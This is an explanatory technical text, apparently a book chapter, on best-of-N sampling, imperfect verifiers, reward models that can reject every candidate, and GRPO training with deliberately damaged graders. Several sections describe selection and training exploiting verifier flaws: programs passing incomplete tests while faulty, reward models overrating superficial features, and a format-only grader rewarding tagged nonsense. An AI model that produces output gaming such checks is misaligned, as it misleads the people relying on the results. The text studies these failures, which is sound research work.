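A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a hint that the verifier often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the working. Accuracy also rose as they increased the number of solutions per problem to 400 and then began to fall, which fits this suspicion.

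A larger batch is more likely to contain a right solution, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one with some feature that the verifier badly overrates, and choosing the highest score tends to select that solution. Cobbe and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a majority vote among the final answers of several top-scoring solutions. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 the best number was about 30. Voting presumably helps because one wrong solution with an unusually high score no longer decides the result by itself.

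### How far best-of-N moves the generator

Best-of-N doesn't change the generator's parameters, but the answers it selects follow a different distribution. That distribution's KL divergence from the original has a simple formula if no two outputs can have the same score.

Let u be the share of the generator's attempts that would score lower than a given output. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of N attempts lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The slope of u^N is N·u^(N−1), and this is how many times as likely best-of-N is to return an output of rank u as a single attempt would be. At the very top, an output becomes N times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-N returns:

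KL = log N + (N − 1) × average of log u = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N attempts. The formula gives 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000, so best-of-N moves the distribution slowly as N grows. The larger generator in OpenAI's summary study reached a KL divergence of 14 through reward training. By this formula, best-of-N would need about three million attempts per prompt to move as far.

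*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Ties between scores are one reason the true value can be lower. Suppose that a perfect verifier scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, and that the hit rate is 1%. Best-of-100 raises the hit rate to 63%, and the KL divergence is about 2.3, well below the 3.6 that the formula gives.

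The output of best-of-N beats a fresh attempt by the same generator at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Each of the N + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(N + 1). With N = 4, the win rate can already reach 80%. But the winner here is the attempt with the higher reward model score, so a 99% win rate with N = 99 is compatible with users seeing no improvement at all.

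### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 10,000 attempts per problem. It measured coverage separately from the ability to find the right answer among the attempts.

Coverage rose over almost the whole range. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH competition problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems. The exception was Pythia on the same contest problems, where none of its eight sizes found a single solution. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit the curve with

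log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b

where k is the number of attempts and both a and b are negative. Each doubling of k then brings the logarithm of coverage closer to zero by the same proportion. The fit was poor in some cases, such as formal proofs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

When software can check each attempt, it can pick out a correct one, so coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) equals the success rate. Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o resolved 24% and cost $39. An issue counted as resolved if any attempt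 passed the benchmark's tests, but a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests yet.

For MATH, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer without an answer key. They took the most common answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The reward model did well on the reasoning part of RewardBench. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the success rate of the selection method that gained most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the same attempts and found that majority voting stays near 43%.

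Majority voting stops improving because more attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time. With ten attempts the right answer sometimes wins, but with 10,000 it practically never does. If the right answer still comes up 20% of the time but no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a large vote will almost certainly pick the right one. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one.

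A reward model could in principle do better, because its input includes the reasoning. To check whether that reasoning is useful, Brown and colleagues graded it in 105 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the expected answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was correct in over 90% of them, and in 11 of the 15 from the hardest problems, where the hit rate was at most 10%. Three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. (That was also the only GSM8K problem for which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.) So the rare right answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had correct reasoning to recognise.

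### A formula for success with an imperfect verifier

Iyengar derives a formula for how a verifier's mistakes limit success. Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the system returns one of the accepted attempts at random. On a given problem, let p be the hit rate, τ (tau) the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

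An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

If the N attempts are independent, the verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, and choosing among the accepted ones at random doesn't change that. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the system returns a correct answer:

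S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

If the hit rate is 5% and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then 4.5% of all answers are both correct and accepted (a = 0.045), and 9.25% are accepted in total (s = 0.0925). About 49% of the accepted answers are therefore correct (a/s = 0.49).

| Attempts | Coverage | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
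| 20 | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 49% |

More attempts help at first because the verifier often rejects every answer when there are only a few. After about 50 attempts it has nearly always accepted one, and the answer it accepts is wrong slightly more than half the time. Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted attempts, the odds of a correct one are

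(τ/f) × p/(1 − p)

The verifier in the example is 18 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so it turns odds of 1 to 19 into 18 to 19. On a problem with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 18 to 999, and success can never exceed 2%. Raising the ceiling to 95% at the original 5% hit rate would require a false positive rate of about 0.25%. People use repeated attempts mainly when the hit rate is low, which is when a seemingly small false positive rate does the most damage.

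On a single attempt, a verifier that can reject answers lowers the success rate from p to τp, because it rejects some correct ones. Iyengar found this with a language model that judged fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software issues. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The formula also implies that a system can stop as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, since later attempts can't raise the chance that an accepted answer is correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping early had about the same success rate as a fixed plan and saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

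Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from drawing attempts from two of them. Iyengar calculated that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would raise success on MATH by five points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### Picking the top score

Best-of-N returns the top-scoring attempt rather than a random accepted one, so its accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores, not on the average precision of all accepted answers. As N grows, the returned answer comes from an ever narrower range at the top of the scale.

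Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, as the number of answers grows, the highest-scoring one will eventually be wrong, even if right answers score higher on average.

For example, suppose half of a model's attempts are right. Right answers score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 4.5 is three standard deviations above the average for both groups, and about one attempt in 740 exceeds it. Above any higher cutoff, most answers are wrong. Scores above 4.5 rarely appear in ten attempts, but the highest score among several thousand is usually in this range. By a rough calculation, the chance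 of choosing a right answer rises from 50% with one attempt to about 75% with ten, then falls to about 50% with 1,000 and towards zero with more.

The reward model in this example would do reasonably well on a benchmark, because it would score the right answer higher in about 80% of pairs. Yano and colleagues show that going from one attempt to two helps whenever this figure is above 50%. But accuracy on pairs doesn't determine the result with 1,000 attempts, which depends on the few highest scores. This could explain why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 solutions, although nobody has checked the scores from that experiment for this pattern.

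Yano and colleagues suggest a way to stop in time. The developer fits two bell curves to the scores of the attempts, assumes that the higher one belongs to the right answers, and estimates when wrong answers will catch up:

N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example, this gives an estimate of about 90 attempts, but wrong answers actually catch up at around 1,000. The estimate is rough, but here it errs on the side of caution. The method would fail if the reward model gave wrong answers a higher average score than correct ones, because the developer would then mistake one group for the other.

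Whether it is better to choose the top-scoring answer or any accepted answer depends on the task. Iyengar compared the two methods using Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the answer with the top Weaver score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top Weaver score gave about 43%, and a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%.

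### Why more judges may not help

Taking the majority view of several judges reduces mistakes when their errors are independent, but not when they all make the same errors. If each of nine judges independently has a 20% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, a majority will accept it only 2% of the time. If all nine accept the same 20% of wrong answers and reject the rest, the majority will also accept 20%.

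Real judges are partly like this. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges marked the answer correct. A majority vote is worse than a single judge on such answers, because the vote will accept them almost every time and the single judge might not.

Adding judges lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.05, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, a factor of 1.03. The extra calls didn't help. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average over all problems hardly changed.

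On GPQA the judges' errors were less alike. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. This raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer can't know in advance which of the two situations applies, so Iyengar recommends checking on a small set of questions with known answers.

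### Programs that pass the tests but don't work

Unit tests check only the cases that somebody thought of, although their pass-or-fail results seem more trustworthy than a judge's verdicts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the consequences on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program really worked.

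One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for long inputs.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that didn't work. This share sets the precision ceiling for repeated attempts. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single, untested attempt by GPT-4o, so choosing by those tests can't bring these models level with GPT-4o, however many programs they write.

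This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that many attempts by a weak model can beat one attempt by a strong one. But on their programming tasks, they used the same tests to choose an answer and to decide whether it was correct. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap they found if they had also used the same tests for both.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result, that wrong programs by stronger models pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are subtle. If GPT-4o had a hit rate of 90% and Vicuna one of 10%, and the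 tests accepted every correct program, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong and about 12% of Vicuna's.

A program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore counted each working program as a gain of 1 and each accepted but faulty one as a loss, and they ignored computing time. When the loss from a faulty program was four times the gain from a working one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, and when the loss was large enough, it was zero.

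The reason is the order in which a model solves problems. If a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only if it is correct more than 80% of the time, since at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). Accepted programs for easy problems are correct more often than that, and the model solves most of these problems within a few attempts. Later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to have a fault they missed. For some model families, including Code Llama, the share of faulty programs grew more slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty for mistakes was small. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

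### Better verifiers in 2026

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve selection without training a new reward model. They asked an existing language model to compare two attempts and score each on a 20-level scale. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable score. They instead averaged all the levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so a judge that split its probability evenly between 15 and 16 produced a score of 15.5.

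Ordinary judges often can't choose between two attempts because they give both the same score. On Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line tasks, this happened in 26.7% of comparisons, while averaged scores never tied. In one example, two attempts had rewritten a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same results. The ordinary judge tied them in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct one in the other 12. If a coin toss settled the ties, it would have been right about 56 times. With averaged scores, the verifier preferred the correct attempt in 77 trials and the faulty one in 23.

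They also ask separately whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output is right and whether the logs contain errors. They repeat each evaluation and average the results, but on Terminal-Bench, going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy on pairs only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct a verifier that misjudges a hard case the same way every time.

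A full tournament, which compares every attempt with every other, would take a lot of computation, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. The system instead arranges the attempts in a random ring, compares neighbours, and then compares all attempts with the few that did best. With 20 attempts per task and five leaders, this method used half as many comparisons as a full tournament and picked a successful attempt for 66.3% of tasks, compared with 67.4% for the full tournament. A single attempt succeeded on 52.6% of tasks.

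Kwok and colleagues report their largest gains on two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ordinary judge | LLM-as-a-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.5% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| HMMT | 52.0% | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 23.5% | 29.7% | 33.0% |

On all three, an ordinary judge already achieves more than half of the improvement. An earlier method based on pairwise comparisons also reached 73.3% on HMMT. Kwok and colleagues don't give the base model or the number of attempts alongside these results, so it is hard to tell how close the selection came to the best possible result.

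On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with one attempt. Using the verifier to select from five attempts raised this to 86.5%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the candidates were one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Their average success rate was 76.1%, selection raised it to 78.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%. The verifier achieved about 38% of the gain possible with perfect selection on the first benchmark and about 25% on the second. Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, so selection improved on the best of the three models by 1.4 percentage points.

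The verifier in these tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5. A model can evidently help to choose between attempts at tasks that it would do worse on itself. But even with only three to five candidates per task, the verifier missed most of the possible gain.

### Training on the winners

Developers can avoid generating N answers to every new question by training the generator to imitate its best answers, a method known as *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The generator writes N answers to each training prompt, a verifier or reward model selects the best, and the developer trains the generator on the selected answers as it would on human examples. Meta used this method in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models, selecting answers with reward models trained on human comparisons. The method is simpler than PPO because it needs no value function and the generator learns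 by ordinary imitation.

This does the extra sampling once, in training, instead of on every question. Drawing 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes a million attempts. Best-of-100 makes 99 more attempts per question than answering once, so it would use a million extra attempts after about 10,100 questions, which a popular assistant reaches quickly.

If the generator learned to imitate best-of-N perfectly, its new hit rate would equal the success rate of best-of-N. With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts would turn a hit rate of 1% into 63%. A second round would start from 63% and need only four attempts per prompt to reach 98%. In practice the gains are smaller, because the generator imitates imperfectly and users' questions differ from the training prompts.

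The generator also learns the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. With the verifier in the table above, 51% of the accepted answers are wrong, so imitating them all perfectly would raise the generator's hit rate from 5% to only 49%. The verifier would accept all of the generator's remaining errors, so a second round would change nothing if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models with imperfect verifiers can't produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models, although they did not test this.

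Keeping every accepted answer also skews the training data towards easy problems. With 100 attempts at each problem, one with a hit rate of 90% contributes about 90 examples and one with a hit rate of 1% contributes about one. Keeping only the highest-ranked answer to each problem gives them equal weight. But if all 100 attempts at a problem are wrong, a reward model that only ranks them will still pick one, and the generator will learn to imitate that wrong answer.

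## When no candidate is good enough: reward models that can reject them all

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring output even when every candidate is bad. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can't prevent this, because the comparisons don't record whether people would have accepted either output.

### Why comparisons leave the score without a zero

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, and that amount can differ from prompt to prompt. If two replies to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two replies to another score −4 and −5, the second pair isn't necessarily worse. No score therefore marks the point where outputs become acceptable.

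Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, looked for a rule to stop drawing attempts once another isn't worth the computation. The median score varied so much between prompts that no single cut-off would work, so they set each prompt's target at the score that only the best 1% of the generator's attempts reach. Their method matched the rewards of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer attempts. But on a hard prompt even the best 1% may be bad, so reaching the target doesn't show that the result is fit to return.

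### Letting people reject every output

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving labellers the option to reject all the outputs they are shown, and use these rejections as training data. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also let labellers say that neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

They adapt a model of choice from the economist Daniel McFadden. Economists use such models to study what people buy, and they call buying nothing the *outside option*. Here the outside option is to reject everything, and its reward is fixed at 0. Every output i has a reward R_i. The model assumes that a labeller adds some random noise to each reward, including the 0, and picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing output i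 from J outputs is

P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the weight of rejection. The probability of rejecting everything is therefore 1 divided by the same denominator. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = log [ P(i) / P(none) ]

For example, suppose people who see outputs A and B reject both 60% of the time, choose A 30% and choose B 10%. A's score is ln(0.3/0.6), or −0.69, and B's is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. The table compares this prompt with an easier one.

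| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Score of A | Score of B | A's share of choices between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 30% | 10% | 60% | −0.69 | −1.79 | 75% |
| Easy prompt | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.91 | 0.81 | 75% |

An ordinary reward model would learn the same difference between A and B on both prompts. With the rejections included, both outputs for the hard prompt score below zero and both outputs for the easy prompt score above zero.

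A score of 0 means that people would choose the output half the time if the only alternative were to reject it. A score of −0.69 means they would choose it a third of the time. "Acceptable" therefore means acceptable to most people, and a minority may still object. The standard can also vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in the answer to a factual question. The reward model learns only how far each output is above or below this standard, without estimating the standard separately.

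Training still makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. When a labeller rejects everything, training lowers the scores of all the outputs, whereas a Bradley–Terry comparison always raises one of them. Rho and Lee warn against removing rejections to balance the dataset, because this would shift the zero point of the scores. In the example, discarding half of the rejections for the hard prompt would leave 30 choices of A for every 30 rejections. This would raise A's score from −0.69 to 0, even though the labellers' opinions of A had not changed.

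### Small batches and a rising threshold

If the reward has a meaningful zero, a system can stop as soon as it finds an acceptable output. Rho and Lee split the budget of attempts into small batches, and the system goes through them as follows.

1. The generator writes one batch of outputs.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best output so far from all batches.
3. If the best score is above a threshold, the system returns that output and stops.
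4. Otherwise it draws another batch. If the budget runs out, it can return nothing or pass the request to a person.

In the fast setting, the threshold is always 0. This saves time but becomes riskier as the number of attempts grows, because each bad output is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. Suppose the generator can't produce an acceptable output for some prompt, and the reward model wrongly scores 1% of the outputs above 0. The chance of accepting a bad output is 1% with one attempt and about 28% with 32.

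The guardrail setting therefore raises the threshold with the number of attempts. Rho and Lee first look for hard prompts by generating 150 outputs for each of 500 prompts. A prompt counts as hard if a statistical test shows that fewer than 5% of the generator's outputs for it would score above 0. At the strict significance level they use, at most one of the 150 outputs can do so. They then pool the scores from the hard prompts and choose the threshold τ_N for N attempts so that

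F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

where F(r) is the share of the pooled outputs that score r or less. The left side is the probability that all N outputs fall below the threshold, and the right side is the probability that a single output falls below 0. The formula thus keeps the chance of accepting something on a hard prompt the same for any number of attempts. If one output in 200 scores above 0, for example, the threshold for 32 attempts must be a score that only about one in 6,400 exceeds. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 attempts to 0.75 for 32.

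Such rare scores are difficult to estimate. Even if all 500 prompts were hard, only about a dozen of the 75,000 outputs would lie above a one-in-6,400 threshold. Developers would also have to recalibrate the thresholds whenever they changed the generator or the reward model.

### What the guardrail blocked

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained Gemma-3-270M, a very small Google model, to write positive reviews, then used 12,000 negative IMDB reviews as prompts and generated two responses to each. Software did all the labelling. A sentiment classifier scored every response from −1 to 1, with anything above 0 counting as acceptable, and Gumbel noise was added to simulate a person choosing one of the two responses or rejecting both. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

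With ordinary best-of-N, the number of false acceptances (unacceptable winners that the reward model scored above 0) rose from 104 with one attempt to 210 with 32. The average true quality of the winners also rose, so the extra attempts didn't make the reviews worse overall. More of the winners, good and bad, now scored above 0. The results for a budget of 32 attempts, which the guardrail and fast settings drew in up to two batches of 16, were:

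| Setting | Acceptable, accepted | Unacceptable, accepted | Acceptable, rejected | Unacceptable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Guardrail | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Fast | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

(Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the counts for each setting add up to 2,000.)

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. It also rejected every output in 884 of the 2,000 cases (44%), although the best output was acceptable in 548 of them. Rho and Lee describe the loss of quality as marginal because the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but the refusals matter more to a user. Compared with a threshold of 0, the guardrail blocked 147 more bad reviews and withheld 486 more good ones. If returning nothing neither helps nor harms the user, this is worthwhile only when a bad output does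 more than 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. That might be true for a medical information service, but it probably isn't for a tool that drafts film reviews.

The fast setting reduced average running time by over 22%. It accepted slightly more bad reviews and slightly fewer good ones than best-of-32, so it looks like a good tradeoff for a low-stakes task.

A best-of-N system that can't reject anything would have returned all 387 unacceptable winners in the first row of the table. A threshold of 0 alone would block 177 of them, but also 74 good reviews. This is arguably better evidence that a zero is useful than the 70% figure, which comes from raising the threshold while keeping the same reward model.

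The simulation makes the method's task easier than it would be with people. The simulated labellers followed the choice model exactly, so the experiment can't show whether real ones do. The true standard was also the same for every prompt, a sentiment score of 0, so the reward model never had to learn that some prompts call for a higher standard.

### Similar outputs and the position of zero

The choice model assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others, an assumption economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose a labeller sees the hard prompt from the example with an exact copy of A added to the candidates. The copy has the same weight as A, so the model predicts that the rejection rate will fall from 60% to 46%. Labellers would presumably still reject everything 60% of the time, because the copy gives them nothing new to like.

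Two outputs from the same generator are often similar, so this assumption can distort training. If two outputs are practically identical and half of all people would accept them, about 50% of labellers will reject both and 25% will choose each one. The fitted score is then ln(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, when it should be 0, so the reward model would learn to be too strict. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable in their setting but say that tasks with closely related options would need a more complex model of the noise.

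*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) deals with the same problem in a model that chooses from a list, such as one that picks the queue for a support ticket. It also fixes the score of "no option fits" at zero, and it refuses lists with duplicates because a duplicated option would count twice. Marín compared the fixed zero with a rejection score that the model learns for each input. Both versions made the right decision equally often, while a model trained without any examples where nothing fits did far worse. If this carries over to reward models, collecting rejections matters more than the formula used to learn from them.

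Developers can also include a refusal as one of the answers in ordinary pairwise data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions that a system must answer from retrieved documents. Its pairs rank declining to answer above any attempt when the documents don't contain the answer, and below any attempt, even a wrong one, when they do. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to recognise unanswerable questions, but it doesn't set a minimum quality for answers to the rest.

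### Whether ordinary scores already contain some of this information

Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how scores compare between prompts, but real reward models' scores may still be informative for such comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest reward model scores. Those responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

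They then used a separate set of responses to estimate each reward model's average score for every prompt, and subtracted that average from the model's scores. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, so best-of-N would have picked the same winners. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three trained only on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their scores had contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, so it learns signs of quality that apply to many of them.

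Selecting responses by a cut-off on ordinary scores is thus better than selecting them at random, although the experiment selected a fixed share of responses and didn't test whether any particular score separates those people accept from those they don't. Training on absolute ratings improved the selection further. At 1.7 billion parameters, a reward model that also learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than one that learned only the differences within prompts. The model that learned the averages was slightly less accurate on pairs of responses to the same prompt, at 75.3% against 76.1%.

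### A standard that rises over time

People can become more likely to reject the same models' answers over time, a difficulty that Rho and Lee's simulation couldn't show. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that didn't change in that period. On average, 17% of the votes rejected both answers, and for the same pair of models this share rose 1.7 percentage points a month.

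Voters' preferences between the models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while rejections kept rising. Chen and colleagues also found this rise when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they accounted for recorded changes in the prompts and the website. They conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI models improved, although we can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

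For 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's choice model, this amounts to lowering every score by about 0.5. An output that scored 0.3 by the earlier standard would score −0.2 by the later one, so a reward model trained on the old votes would accept it, but most later voters would not. Combining rejections from both periods in one dataset would put the zero between the two standards.

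Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models. Across 18 models, the correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could do something similar by asking people to judge a fixed set of old outputs alongside each new batch. The correction keeps the standard constant, but if users now need better answers, the reward model should learn the higher standard.

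## A faulty grader used for choosing and for training

A faulty grader can select a wrong answer from a batch or, when used for training, lead the generator to produce wrong answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (October 2026), Yi Hou damaged a grader in controlled ways and used the damaged versions for both selection and training, to see which the errors harmed more.

The generator was OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open base model with one billion parameters, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The undamaged grader is a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. Hou damaged it in two ways. One version reverses a fixed share of its scores at random, so some correct answers get a reward of 0 and some wrong ones get 1. The other checks only the format and gives 1 to any response that has the required tags around its reasoning and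 answer.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into training

Hou trained the model with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a variant of PPO that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1. PPO uses a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this network is typically as large as the generator. GRPO replaces it with a comparison of several answers to the same question. Each training step has four parts.

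1. The generator writes a group of answers to each question. Hou used 32 questions per step and 8 answers per question.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, in this case 1 or 0.
3. The software calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the generator's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

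The formula for the third part is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a stronger push when it is rare. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The other common convention gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

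GRPO also uses PPO's limit on how far one batch can move the generator. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the intended direction, the software stops pushing it further. Hou tested this limit by making 32 updates from each batch, so that the later updates used answers from an older version of the generator. Accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training when the limit was on, but fell by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points when it was off.

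### Why training needs some correct answers to begin with

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. The generator then learns nothing from the group, however good the grader is. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes saving up answers with nonzero advantages until they fill a batch, which avoids wasted updates. That doesn't help much if the generator almost never produces a correct answer.

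Hou measured the untrained model's hit rate with three prompts:

| Prompt | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The question and a request to box the final answer | 0.23% |
| A description of the required format, then the question | 0.08% |
| The same description, three worked examples, then the question | 18.27% |

With the second prompt, 62.6% of the responses had the right tags, but many had nonsense between the tags, such as the question again or fragments of web code. The model's output often wasn't an attempt at an answer, although the results with the third prompt show that it could do some of the arithmetic.

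At a hit rate of 0.08%, a group of eight answers is entirely wrong with probability 0.9992^8, or 99.4%. A training run of 200 steps would go through 6,400 groups and find a correct answer in only about 40 of them. At 18.27%, about 20% of groups should be entirely wrong, so about 80% should provide a training signal. The actual share was lower, at 72% at the start of one run and 44% at the start of another. We would expect a lower share if the model almost never solves some questions.

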